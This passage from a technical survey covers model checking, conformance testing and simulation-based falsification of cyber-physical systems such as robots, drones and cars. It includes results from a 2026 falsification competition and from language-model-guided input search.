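The robot's controller acts exactly once a second, but in a timed automaton the delay can be any real number within given limits, so a clock has infinitely many possible readings. The checker can group these readings into a finite number of classes, where all readings in a class allow the same steps, now and later. If the automaton has one clock and compares it only with whole numbers up to 2, the classes are exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, between 1 and 2, exactly 2, and above 2. With several clocks, the checker also has to record which one will reach its next whole number first, but the number of classes remains finite. Uppaal is a widely used model checker for timed automata.

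Other models attach probabilities to the steps, and the question becomes how likely a violation is. If the controller can still choose between actions, the checker computes the worst case. The probability $P(s)$ of hitting the wall from state $s$ satisfies

$$P(s) = \max_{a}\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,P(s'),$$

where $a$ ranges over the permitted actions and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. At the wall $P$ is 1, and where the robot has stopped for good it is 0. PRISM is a tool that solves such equations.

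Suppose the corrected robot relies on a camera. Within 3 metres of the wall, the camera fails to detect the wall with probability 0.1 each second, and after a miss the robot keeps its speed. From (2, 2), a miss now or in the next second causes a crash, so the probability of a crash is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. From (3, 1), a crash requires three misses in a row, with probability 0.001. The worst-case crash probability from the start is therefore 0.19, and a rule against speeding up at 4 metres would reduce it to 0.001.

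That calculation assumes that the misses are independent. If glare hides the wall either during the whole approach or not at all, the robot crashes with probability 0.1 on both routes, a hundred times the probability calculated for the slower route. Engineers run the same risk whenever they replace a perception network with a table of error rates, as they have done for TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft follow the taxiway. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) also replaces learned perception with a probabilistic model. Statistical model checking estimates probabilities such as the chance of a crash by running random simulations instead of solving equations.

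### Too many states

With distances from 0 to 5 and speeds from 0 to 2, the robot has 18 conceivable states. Ten such robots in one warehouse have $18^{10}$ conceivable combined states, more than 3.5 trillion. This growth, called state explosion, is the main obstacle to model checking, and finer steps in distance or speed make it worse.

One remedy is to merge states. For the corrected robot, we could ignore the speed and keep three zones: far (4 or 5 metres), near (1 to 3 metres) and the wall. The abstract model has a step from one zone to another whenever some state in the first has a step to some state in the second. It therefore contains every run of the original model and may contain extra ones, so it is an over-approximation, like the enclosures of the closed-loop tools.

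The safety proof fails at first because the abstract model has a path from far to near to the wall. The tool then checks whether the original robot can follow that path. It can't, because it enters the near zone only at 3 metres with speed 1 or at 2 metres with speed 2, and braking stops it in time from both. The counterexample is spurious, and it arises because the near zone also contains the state (1, 2), which the robot never reaches and where braking would come too late.

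The tool now splits the near zone into states from which braking still avoids the wall and states from which it doesn't. In the refined model, the far zone leads only to itself and to the states from which braking works. Those braking states lead only to each other. This completes the proof. The split is a discrete version of the braking car's invariant, which compares the stopping distance with the distance left.

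Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement repeats this cycle until it finds a proof or a counterexample that is also possible in the original model. The cycle always ends on a finite model, because the tool can split zones only until each one contains a single state, but it may run forever on a hybrid system.

### Handing the search to a solver

Bounded model checking avoids listing states by turning all runs of up to $K$ steps into one formula:

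$$\text{Init}(X_0)\wedge T(X_0,X_1)\wedge\dots\wedge T(X_{K-1},X_K)\wedge\neg\Phi(X_0,\dots,X_K).$$

Here $X_k$ is the state after $k$ steps, Init describes the starting states, $T$ the permitted steps and $\Phi$ the requirement. A constraint solver such as Z3 looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a violating run. If it shows that there are none, the formula is unsatisfiable and the requirement holds for $K$ steps. For the robot that brakes from 2 metres, the formula is unsatisfiable for $K=3$ and satisfiable for $K=4$, so a proof for three steps would not cover the crash, which happens one second later.

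The method also works directly on program code. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reports using it on a drone's C code with ESBMC, a checker that treats the inputs as unknown values and so covers all possible inputs.

*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) applies bounded model checking to whole drone missions. The modeled drone moves on a three-dimensional grid, and its state consists of a mode (such as takeoff, flight, obstacle avoidance, landed or failed), a position and a battery level. Each move covers at most one cell along each axis and uses the same amount of battery. Obstacles are boxes standing on the ground, and no-fly zones are rectangles that apply at every altitude.

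The drone follows a fixed policy. It normally takes the step that brings it closest to its destination, but it climbs one cell if an obstacle blocks that step and moves sideways if a no-fly zone does. The requirement $\Phi$ is that the drone avoids all obstacles and no-fly zones, never runs out of battery, never enters the failure mode, and lands at its destination within $K$ steps.

Conventional bounded model checking would fix the obstacles in advance. Ul Ain and colleagues make their positions and sizes unknowns too, and ask whether

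$$\exists\,\theta\;\exists\,X_0,\dots,X_K:\quad \text{Run}(X_0,\dots,X_K,\theta)\wedge\neg\Phi(X_0,\dots,X_K,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is a layout of obstacles and zones within stated ranges, and Run means that the drone follows its policy in that layout. A satisfiable query gives both a layout and a flight that goes wrong in it. An unsatisfiable one proves that the policy succeeds in every layout within the ranges. With two obstacles and two no-fly zones, the ranges that Ul Ain and colleagues call "safe" allow more than $10^{16}$ layouts. Simulating a million of them per second would take centuries.

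They ran queries with one to four obstacles and one to four zones. The "safe" ranges keep these away from the drone's normal route, and the "risky" ranges put them on or near it. On a grid of 100 cells per side, all 3,643 "safe" queries were unsatisfiable and all 3,526 "risky" ones were satisfiable. The slowest "safe" query took 9.6 seconds, and the slowest "risky" one took 2.3 seconds. Satisfiable queries tend to be faster because the solver can stop at the first violation. Larger grids slow the solver down. In four hours, it completed 39,051 "safe" queries on a grid of 25 cells per side, compared with 3,643 on the grid of 100.

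The verdicts are unsurprising. In one proof that Ul Ain and colleagues explain in detail, the drone never goes beyond 28 on the y-axis and every obstacle and zone begins at 38 or more, so a map is enough to show that they never meet. In their counterexample, which Z3 found in 0.41 seconds, a no-fly zone lies across the start of the route. A satisfiable query shows only that at least one layout makes the policy fail, not how many do. The method would be most useful for ranges between these extremes, where the outcome isn't obvious from a map.

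The proofs also depend on a simple model that leaves out speed and continuous motion. They check safety only at the grid positions that the drone visits, so they do not cover a real drone that overshoots a turn.

### Checking what a machine decides

The drone model contains no camera or neural network. Dennis and colleagues deliberately leave out perception. They study machines in which a control system handles continuous motion and a rational agent makes high-level decisions. A rational agent is a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, so it can output a reason for each choice. Their examples are search and rescue, satellites and adaptive cruise control.

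For such a machine, they replace the requirement that nothing bad ever happens with one about the agent's beliefs:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{bad}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\text{bad},$$

where $\mathbf{B}$ means "the agent believes that". The aim is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. To do so, they work out from the program which perceptions it can receive, such as "car ahead", and let the model checker try every combination. Ten yes-or-no perceptions give 1,024 combinations at each step. The proof then needs no model of the road or the camera, and it holds however badly a perception network performs.

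A guarantee about the road requires an additional assumption. For a cruise control agent, the argument might be

$$\underbrace{\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{B}\,\text{close}\rightarrow\text{brake})}_{\text{model checker}}\;\wedge\;\underbrace{\mathbf{G}(\text{close}\rightarrow\mathbf{B}\,\text{close})}_{\text{assumption}}\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbf{G}(\text{close}\rightarrow\text{brake}).$$

If a neural network detects the other car, the assumption is that the network never misses a car that is close. Nobody can prove this for real camera images, but Dennis and colleagues' method makes the assumption explicit. They argue that in a model of the entire system and its surroundings, such assumptions can be so implicit that even the modellers don't notice them.

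The checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs the agent's actual program along every possible path, which avoids errors caused by differences between the program and a model of it. Checking programs is typically much slower than checking models. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that this doesn't slow the robot, because the check takes place before operation. The paper gives the example of checking that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy that property without actually reaching the goal.

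In *Safe-ROS* (2025), AJPF checks an agent that serves only as a robot's safety function. This is a good use of the method because a small agent with few perceptions is easier to check than the entire control software.

### Testing a machine against its model

A proof about a model applies to a machine only if the machine behaves like the model. In model-driven testing, engineers derive tests from the model, run them on the machine and compare its responses with the model's. The machine conforms to the model if, for every sequence of inputs, it responds only in ways that the model allows. For a physical machine, this definition needs a tolerance, because a robot meant to stop at 1 metre will stop slightly before or after that point.

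A model checker can generate the tests. If we ask it to prove that the corrected robot never reaches (2, 2), it returns the counterexample (5, 0), (4, 1), (2, 2). We can turn this into a test in which the robot is told to speed up twice, then left to brake, and is expected to stop 1 metre from the wall. Repeating this for every state and step gives tests that cover the entire model. If the real robot stops at 0.7 metres and the tolerance is 0.1, it fails the conformance test, even though it never touched the wall. The failure matters because the safety proof assumed stronger braking than the real robot has.

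Tests can usually refute conformance but not prove it. They can prove it for a machine whose number of states has a known upper limit, because there is a finite set of tests that only a conforming machine can pass. However, each additional state that the machine might have multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of possible inputs. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so its number of states has no such limit.

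### Learning the model from runs

Many simulators are too complicated for a model checker, and some are closed programs that nobody outside the supplier can inspect. Black-box checking gets around this by learning a finite model from the simulator's behaviour. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, presents a tool for this called FalCAuN and tests it on the car with automatic transmission. In his experiments the throttle is either 0 or 100 and the brake either 0 or 325, which leaves four possible inputs at each step. For the outputs, FalCAuN records only on which side of the requirements' thresholds they lie, for example whether the speed is above or below 120. It then works in a loop:

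1. Learn a Mealy machine, a finite automaton that gives an output for every input, from the runs so far.
2. Model-check this machine against the requirement.
3. If there is a counterexample, replay its inputs on the simulator. If the simulator violates the requirement too, report the violation. Otherwise use the run to correct the machine and go back to step 2.
4. If there is no counterexample, search for inputs on which the machine and the simulator differ. If there are any, correct the machine and go back to step 2. Otherwise report that the requirement holds.

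Step 3 resembles abstraction refinement, but the learned machine can lack some of the simulator's behaviours, so it is not an over-approximation. Waga acknowledges that the verdict in step 4 can therefore be wrong. In that step, FalCAuN concentrates on inputs with low robustness values, where an overlooked violation is most likely.

Waga compared FalCAuN with Breach, a tool that searches for each violation separately. FalCAuN's best version found at least as many violations as Breach on every set of requirements. For five versions of "in third gear, the speed is above a given value", it found 4.9 violations on average and Breach found 2. The learned machine is most useful when there are many similar requirements. In a set of 36 requirements, both tools found 31 violations, but FalCAuN took 8 minutes and Breach took 36 minutes. For nine simple speed limits, Breach was faster, taking 12 minutes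 while FalCAuN took 69.

The learned machines had about 20 to 1,900 states, and they were not reliable models of the car in general. Waga checked ten machines that FalCAuN had learned for the 36 requirements against four new requirements. For a speed limit of 90, all ten machines produced a counterexample, and five of these were real. For the other three requirements, the machines produced 24 counterexamples, none of them real, though most came close to a violation.

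In the 2026 competition, FalCAuN found a violation of AT1, the speed limit of 120, in all ten attempts, with 448 simulations each. Random testing found none in ten attempts, with up to 1,500 simulations each. But Khandait and colleagues could not confirm some of FalCAuN's other results, because the tool ignores part of what the signals do between samples. If the gap between two cars must eventually reach 8 and does so only between two samples, FalCAuN reports a violation that did not occur.

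ARIsTEO, another tool in the competition, learns a fast substitute for simulators that take hours per run. It searches the substitute for failures, checks each one on the original simulator, and uses those that don't occur there to improve the substitute.

Sometimes engineers can't choose the inputs freely and have to learn a model from recorded runs. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called MELA. The main difficulty is turning numbers into a few symbols. For a network intrusion detector, MELA divided the number of data flows into three ranges (below 454, 454 to 3,500, and above 3,500) because the detector's behaviour changed at those values. The automata built from MELA's divisions had 49 percent fewer states and transitions on average than those built from divisions chosen by experts, and were 42 percent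 more accurate.

MELA measures conformance as accuracy on runs it did not learn from. Once accuracy passes the user's threshold, a model checker tests the automaton against the requirements and reports whether each is satisfied, vacuously satisfied or violated. A "satisfied" verdict therefore proves the requirement only for the automaton, which may still predict some runs wrongly.

### Cutting a model down to one property

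If engineers do have the system's code and equations, they can also remove whatever a given requirement doesn't depend on. Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, did this for a drone with an emergency parachute. The requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{battery low}\wedge\text{airborne}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,\Delta]}\,\text{deployed}\big),$$

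so the parachute must open within a time $\Delta$ whenever the battery runs low in flight. The controller contained a bug, modelled on a real one, that kept the parachute closed outside a certain range of altitudes. Sayom and Garcia reduced the flight modes to two, normal navigation and parachute, and the physics to battery level and altitude.

A full simulation of the failure took 24.7 seconds, while a run of the reduced model takes less than half a second. Sayom and Garcia report a speed-up of more than ten times, but these two figures imply about fifty. The reduced model violated the requirement in 80 of 200 runs with varying conditions. After they corrected the bug, it violated the requirement in none of 200 runs.

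They checked on examples, but did not prove, that the reduced model and the full simulation give the same verdict. They also knew about the bug beforehand and kept the part of the controller that contained it. Removing modes, unlike merging states, does not keep every behaviour of the original. The reduced model has no landing mode, so if that mode had also blocked the parachute, the model could not have shown it. Their evaluation covers one drone, one requirement and one bug, so it doesn't show how often such a reduction would hide a fault.

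### From simulated scenarios to a test track

For a self-driving car in traffic, the model also has to describe other road users, which engineers can specify precisely in a scenario language. A program in Scenic, one such language, describes a family of situations and their probabilities, for example a pedestrian who starts to cross after a random delay. VerifAI, a companion toolkit, picks situations from the family, runs each in a simulator and computes the robustness value of the safety requirement.

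Other researchers want to automate scenario writing. Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models*, had GPT-4 turn the Texas driving handbook into scenarios. In simulation, one driving system failed to stop at a stop sign, another hit the car in front and a third did not react to a pedestrian. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) starts from OpenSCENARIO DSL, a declarative language for describing scenarios, and combines logic programming with motion planning and runtime monitoring.

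Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether violations found in this way also occur with a real car. They built a detailed simulation of a test site in California and wrote a Scenic program in which the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The program varies the delay before the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). The requirement was $\mathbf{G}(\text{distance}>2.5)$, where distance is measured in metres between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.

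Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2 percent violated the requirement. Fremont and colleagues selected seven tests for the track, where a Lincoln with the open-source driving software Apollo met a dummy on a motorised platform. They repeated each test several times:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
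| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The requirement failed in 62.5 percent of the runs that the simulation had predicted to be unsafe and in about 7 percent of the others, so the simulation was a good guide to which tests were worth the effort. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for around 25 runs. However, 23 runs of seven hand-picked tests are too few to estimate how often a scenario that looks safe in simulation is dangerous on the road.

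The recordings also helped explain the failures. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The remaining four violations were planning failures, in which Apollo switched between yielding and overtaking. A test of the perception network alone would have missed most of these failures.

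Individual runs differed greatly from their simulations. In one test, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real one came within 1.94 metres on its first run. In another, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Some of the variation came from the equipment, since someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Repeated simulations of the same test also differed, so some of the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

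Fremont and colleagues measured how closely simulated runs matched real ones using the Skorokhod distance, the largest deviation between two runs in position or time. A difference of 1 metre at a single point counts as 1, and so does a delay of 1 second throughout. If this distance has a known upper bound, a requirement that a simulated run meets by a large enough margin also holds for the real run. For the four runs with accurate position data, the average distance between the real car's path and its simulations was between 5 and 11. Even with the smallest of these values as the bound, a simulated car would have to stay more than 7.5 metres from the pedestrian to guarantee the required 2.5 metres on the track. In all seven selected tests, the simulated car came within 5.95 metres of the pedestrian.

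## How do tools search for a violation by simulation?

Falsification searches for a counterexample by running simulations. The robustness value turns this search into a minimisation problem. With $M$ for the model, $X_0$ for the set of starting states and $u$ for the input signal, a tool tries to make

$$\min_{x_0\in X_0,\;u}\;\rho\big(\varphi, M(x_0,u)\big)$$

as small as it can. It doesn't have to find the true minimum. Any run with a value below zero is a counterexample, so the search can stop there.

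Some problems vary only the input signal and others only the starting state. In the ARCH-COMP falsification category, the car with automatic transmission always starts at rest, so tools search over throttle and brake signals. In another problem, an F16 aircraft must avoid hitting the ground for 15 seconds. It has no input signal, so tools search over the starting roll, pitch and yaw angles.

### From a signal to ten numbers

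A throttle signal has a value at every moment, which is too much for a search to vary freely. Tools therefore choose values at a few control points and interpolate between them. For AT1, the requirement that the car's speed stay at or below 120 for 20 seconds, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues simulate 50 seconds with seven throttle values, 8.3 seconds apart, and three brake values, 25 seconds apart. A candidate input is then a vector of ten numbers:

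$$(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_7,\,b_1,b_2,b_3)\in[0,100]^7\times[0,325]^3.$$

The search repeats four steps:

1. Propose a vector.
2. Interpolate it into signals and simulate the car.
3. Compute the robustness value of the run.
4. If the value is negative, report a counterexample. Otherwise record the vector with its score and go back to step 1, until the simulation budget runs out.

Suppose the first proposal is the near miss, (100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which scores about +0.4. If the next proposal raises the other four throttle values to 100, the score falls to −0.2 and the search ends.

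A tool that uses only input vectors and their scores has no basis for choosing that change. The last two throttle values cannot affect the score, because they apply long after second 20, but the tool doesn't have this information. Few inputs violate the requirement, since even full throttle exceeds the limit by only 0.2. In the competition's fixed input format, throttle and brake can each change every 5 seconds, so eight values determine the first 20 seconds. If each of them had to lie in the best tenth of its range, a random vector would succeed on average once in a hundred million tries.

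The choice of control points also affects which violations a search finds. AT51 requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after each shift into it. Khandait and colleagues report that when participants could choose the shape of the signals, random sampling found a violation of AT51 in one of ten attempts. With the fixed format, it found one in all ten, after 20.5 simulations on average. The fixed format lets the throttle jump, which probably makes the gearbox shift back and forth more often.

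### Choosing the next proposal

The tools differ mainly in step 1. The simplest approach is hill climbing, which makes a small change to the best vector so far and keeps the change if the score falls. It can get stuck at a vector where every small change raises the score, even though a violation exists elsewhere.

Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse vector to escape such places. It accepts an increase of $\Delta$ in the score with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$ and gradually lowers the "temperature" $T$. For an increase of 1, the probability is 37 percent at $T=1$ and less than 1 in 20,000 at $T=0.1$, so the search accepts worse vectors often at first and rarely later. An early paper, *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*, introduced a random walk of this kind guided by robustness values. ATheNA uses simulated annealing today.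 Another common method, CMA-ES, draws a group of vectors from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards those with the lowest scores.

Bayesian optimisation makes more use of past runs. It uses the scores so far to compute an expected score and an uncertainty for every untried vector. It then simulates a vector whose expected score is low, or whose uncertainty is large enough that the true score could be low. Ψ-TaLiRo's version works on all the requirements for a model at once, so a run that comes close to violating one requirement can help find a violation of another.

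Surrogate models, such as the fast substitute that ARIsTEO learns, replace the simulator for most of the search. FlexiFal's surrogate is a decision tree that predicts the score directly from the input values, while ARIsTEO and FReaK learn how the system behaves over time. FReaK's model is linear in a larger set of variables, so a solver can compute the input with the lowest score in the model.

Kötz and Åkesson (2026), in *Learning Neural Hybrid Surrogates for Gradient-Based Falsification*, train neural networks to reproduce both a system's modes and its motion within each mode. Their surrogate is differentiable as long as the order of the modes stays the same, so they can calculate how each input value should change instead of trying changes at random. The minimum in the robustness formula has no derivative where two values are equal, and they replace it with

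$$\min(a_1,\dots,a_m)\approx-\frac1s\log\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-s a_i}.$$

With their setting of $s=2$, the approximation gives 0.99 for the values 1 and 3, but 0.65 for two values of 1. It is always a little too low, so it can be negative for a run that meets the requirement. A final simulation on the original system catches such errors.

The method was tested on a benchmark model of five cars driving in a line, with only 20 simulations per attempt. It found violations of four of the six requirements in a competitive number of simulations, but did not consistently find violations of the other two. In a corrected version of the model, every requirement failed almost immediately, so the standard version is hard partly because some of its details differ from the original design.

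Reinforcement learning lets the search get feedback during a simulation, whereas most of the other methods choose a whole input signal and get one score after the run. CRLFal, which first entered the competition in 2026, uses a neural network to choose the signal piece by piece while the simulation runs. After each piece, a monitor calculates how much the system's latest behaviour contributed to a violation, and the network gets this as its reward. Adaptive stress testing, a method used for aircraft collision avoidance, also uses reinforcement learning to find likely failures.

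### When the score is a poor guide

All these methods work best if the score changes gradually as the input approaches a violation, but often it doesn't. Nested minima and maxima create sharp edges and many separate low points. Signals that take only a few values create plateaus. In the gear requirements, for example, the score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5, so small changes to the throttle don't show which direction would lower it.

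Another difficulty arises when a formula combines signals measured in different units. Suppose that a car must always stay below sixth gear and below a speed of 130:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(\text{gear}<6\;\wedge\;\text{speed}<130).$$

The score of an "and" is the smaller of its two parts' scores. If the car has only four gears, the first part can never fail, but its score in fourth gear is just 2. The overall score therefore depends on the speed only above 128, so a run that peaks at 90 and a run that peaks at 127 both score 2, although the second is much closer to a violation.

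"Or" has the same problem with the larger score. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem and illustrate it with

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(\text{rpm}>4000\rightarrow\text{speed}>20),\qquad \rho=\inf_{t\in[0,30]}\max\big(4000-\text{rpm}(t),\;\text{speed}(t)-20\big).$$

At 3000 revolutions per minute, the expression inside the infimum is 1000 whether the speed is 25 or 50. In revolutions per hour, the expression would be 60,000, and speed would matter even less. Changing the units doesn't alter which runs violate the requirement, but it can prevent a search from finding them. Zhang and colleagues multiplied one signal and its limits by powers of ten, and on some requirements the tool Breach went from finding a violation in all 30 trials to finding none.

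To avoid comparing the two parts, their tool picks one in each round and applies hill climbing to that part's score alone. It chooses between them like a gambler facing two slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to try both but wants to play the better one more often. The reward for picking a part is the improvement in its score relative to its own earlier scores, so the units cancel. This made the search almost insensitive to rescaling. Even without rescaling, it raised the average on two sets of requirements for the car with automatic transmission from about 20 successes in 30 trials to more than 29.

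ForeSee extends the idea to formulas with many parts. It follows one path down through the formula, scores the parts on that path numerically, and checks only whether each other part is true or false. If it chooses speed in the gear example, the score becomes 130 minus the peak speed, so the run that peaks at 127 gets a lower, and therefore better, score than the one that peaks at 90. ForeSee chooses the path by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries several branches briefly and then runs more simulations on those where the score falls most. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) had already applied tree search to the input signal.

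### The 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the 2026 falsification category. Each team ran its tool ten times per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. Because the teams used their own computers, the comparison uses the number of simulations rather than running time. Tanmay Khandait, who is also on the Ψ-TaLiRo team, then used a separate program to check whether each submitted input was within the permitted range and violated the requirement.

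The check is strict enough to reject results because of rounding. In a fuel-control problem, the pedal angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO found inputs just below this limit, but the file format rounded them to 61.2, so the program rejected them.

The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten in the fixed input format, with the average number of simulations per success in brackets. A dash means that the team submitted no result.

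| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| AT51 (first gear) | 10 (21) | 10 (41) | 10 (34) | 10 (36) | 10 (10) |
| AT54 (fourth gear) | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (37) |
| Magnet with neural controller | 10 (277) | – | 10 (127) | 10 (158) | 10 (76) |
| The same, wider tolerance | 4 (358) | – | 5 (809) | 10 (170) | 0 |

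GLLMPro, which uses a language model to propose inputs, found a violation of requirement AT1 in the first simulation of every attempt, while random search never found one. For the fourth-gear requirement, however, random search needed less than a third as many simulations as GLLMPro.

Khandait and colleagues declared no winner, and the results are hard to compare. The Ψ-TaLiRo team submitted no new results, so the report repeats the tool's 2025 figures. Ψ-TaLiRo's 1,500 simulations also had to cover all the car requirements together. ATheNA's team studied each model and wrote by hand a helpful extra score for each requirement. FReaK, the strongest tool of 2025, did not take part.

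### Language models that propose inputs

GLLMPro sends GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of earlier runs. GPT-5 returns up to eight input vectors at a time. A program discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tested, and simulates the system on the rest.

LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented in September 2026, works similarly but requests one vector at a time and includes the ten latest runs in the prompt. For their main tests, they used GPT-5 mini and allowed only 100 simulations per attempt to limit costs. They compared LLM-Falsifier with the best 2025 result for each of 21 requirements, ranking tools by the number of successful attempts and then by the average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six requirements, it found a violation in the first simulation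 of all ten attempts.

A purely numerical method has no information before its first simulation, but a language model can use the meaning of the words. The full reasoning of the GPT-5 models is not available, so Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues looked at the output of a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, on AT1. The output began, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed," and the model's first vector was full throttle and no braking. AT6a limits the speed only if the engine stays below 3000 rpm. For this requirement, the model wrote that it had to keep the engine speed low while exceeding the speed limit early. It thus avoided runs that push the engine past 3000 rpm and satisfy the formula vacuously.

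LLM-Falsifier never found a violation for AT51, AT54, the magnet requirement with the wider tolerance, or a steam condenser with a neural controller. For the original magnet requirement, it found one in one of ten attempts. FReaK had found violations for all of these in every attempt, after an average of 2 to 45 simulations, so counterexamples exist. But the teams chose their own signal shapes in this part of the competition, so FReaK may have searched among different inputs than LLM-Falsifier did.

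The cap of 100 simulations probably explains some of the failures. GLLMPro found violations of both magnet requirements in every attempt but needed more than 150 simulations on average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the failures on the gear requirements to the plateaus in the score.

### Do the names explain the success?

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues repeated the tests with a cheaper model, GPT-5 nano, and four versions of the prompt to find out which information helps. The first version contains only numbered inputs, their ranges and the scores. The second adds the signal names and the formula, and the third adds output values during each run, such as the speed every 8.3 seconds.

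The fourth adds the critical time, which is the moment that determines the score. For AT1, this is the moment of peak speed. In a nested formula such as

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[1,3]}(x\ge0),$$

the outer operator might find that the window starting from second 2 is the worst. The score then comes from the highest value of $x$ between seconds 3 and 5. If that occurs at second 3, the prompt names second 3, because lowering $x$ there lowers the score.

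These are some of the results, again as successes out of ten with average simulations in brackets:

| Requirement | Numbers only | Plus names and formula | Plus output values | Plus critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| AT6a | 7 (42.6) | 9 (33.9) | 10 (15.3) | 10 (9.7) |
| F16 | 10 (3.3) | 10 (4.1) | 10 (1.9) | 10 (3.2) |
| CC5 (line of cars) | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |

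For AT1, the names and the formula provide nearly all of the gain. For AT6a, the output values help more, and the critical time reduces the number of simulations by about another third. For CC5, a complicated requirement on the line of cars, the names and the formula make the search much worse.

The second prompt adds both the names and the formula, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A language model can also do well without either. For another requirement on the magnet, GPT-5 nano found a violation at its first simulation in all ten attempts with the numbers-only prompt, while random search failed in all ten. Perhaps the model's first guess was a regular pattern, such as the same value at every control point, which random sampling almost never produces.

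ATheNA's result on AT1 also suggests that knowing what the inputs mean is not enough to find a violation. Its team wrote an extra score that rewards high throttle and low braking, the same idea that appeared in words in gpt-oss-20b's output, yet ATheNA failed in all ten attempts. Its simulated annealing moves towards the extreme values by random steps, and here a small shortfall is enough to miss the violation. A language model can propose exactly 100 for throttle and 0 for braking. FalCAuN, which allows only a few fixed values including these extremes, also found a violation every time. So did CRLFal, as well as Part-X, another search method in Ψ-TaLiRo. Neither used the input names, and both needed only about 30 simulations.

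Another possible explanation is that the benchmark was in the language models' training data. The car model has been public for more than a decade, and the brake range of 0 to 325 is distinctive enough to identify it even without signal names. Researchers could test this by giving the signals misleading names or by using an unpublished system, but neither team reports doing so.

A search that uses fewer simulations can still take longer. For the car, each round took 82 seconds on average with GPT-5 mini and 4 seconds with gpt-oss-20b. A language model is therefore most useful when each simulation is slow or expensive. The stronger models did better on some hard problems. GPT-5 mini found a violation of a requirement on all five cars in every attempt, GPT-5 nano in one attempt, and gpt-oss-20b in none.

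### When the controller is a network

All of these searches can treat the controller as a black box, so the same loop works if a neural network replaces a conventional controller. The tools don't have to enclose the network's outputs, as the closed-loop verifiers do. But a different controller changes how the score responds to the inputs, so a method that worked before may fail.

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared conventional and neural-network controllers in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, using nine systems that included cruise control, automatic parking and a wind turbine. They trained the networks by reinforcement learning and applied four search algorithms, with 30 trials each and up to 300 simulations per trial. At least one algorithm found a violation in eight of the nine conventional systems, but in only 11 of the 23 versions with a neural network.

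This difference may arise because the networks are safer or because their violations are harder to find. Song and colleagues concluded that existing methods fail on several systems with networks and called for new methods that use the network's structure. *RQ2*, the study's companion page, considers both explanations. It interprets some failed searches as a sign of better controllers, and says that networks can also create more local minima and points without a derivative.

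Some results clearly show a weakness in the search. For one network that controls the mixture of air and fuel in an engine, one algorithm found a violation in all 30 trials, after about seven simulations on average, while two others never found any. Other results show a real difference between controllers. All four algorithms found a violation for the conventional water-tank controller in every trial, but never found one for the two networks. The opposite happened in automatic parking, where both networks failed at the first simulation in every trial and no algorithm found a violation for the conventional controller.

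The 2026 results for the magnet show that general-purpose tools can find violations in a system with a neural controller. Every tool in the table that tried the standard version succeeded in all ten attempts. Widening the tolerance from 0.065 to 0.085, for a target of 2, makes a violation harder to find. Only GLLMPro still succeeded every time, while ForeSee succeeded in half its attempts and Ψ-TaLiRo in none. The signal names "reference" and "position" do not suggest which sequence of targets will cause a violation, so GLLMPro may have benefited more from the scores of earlier runs.

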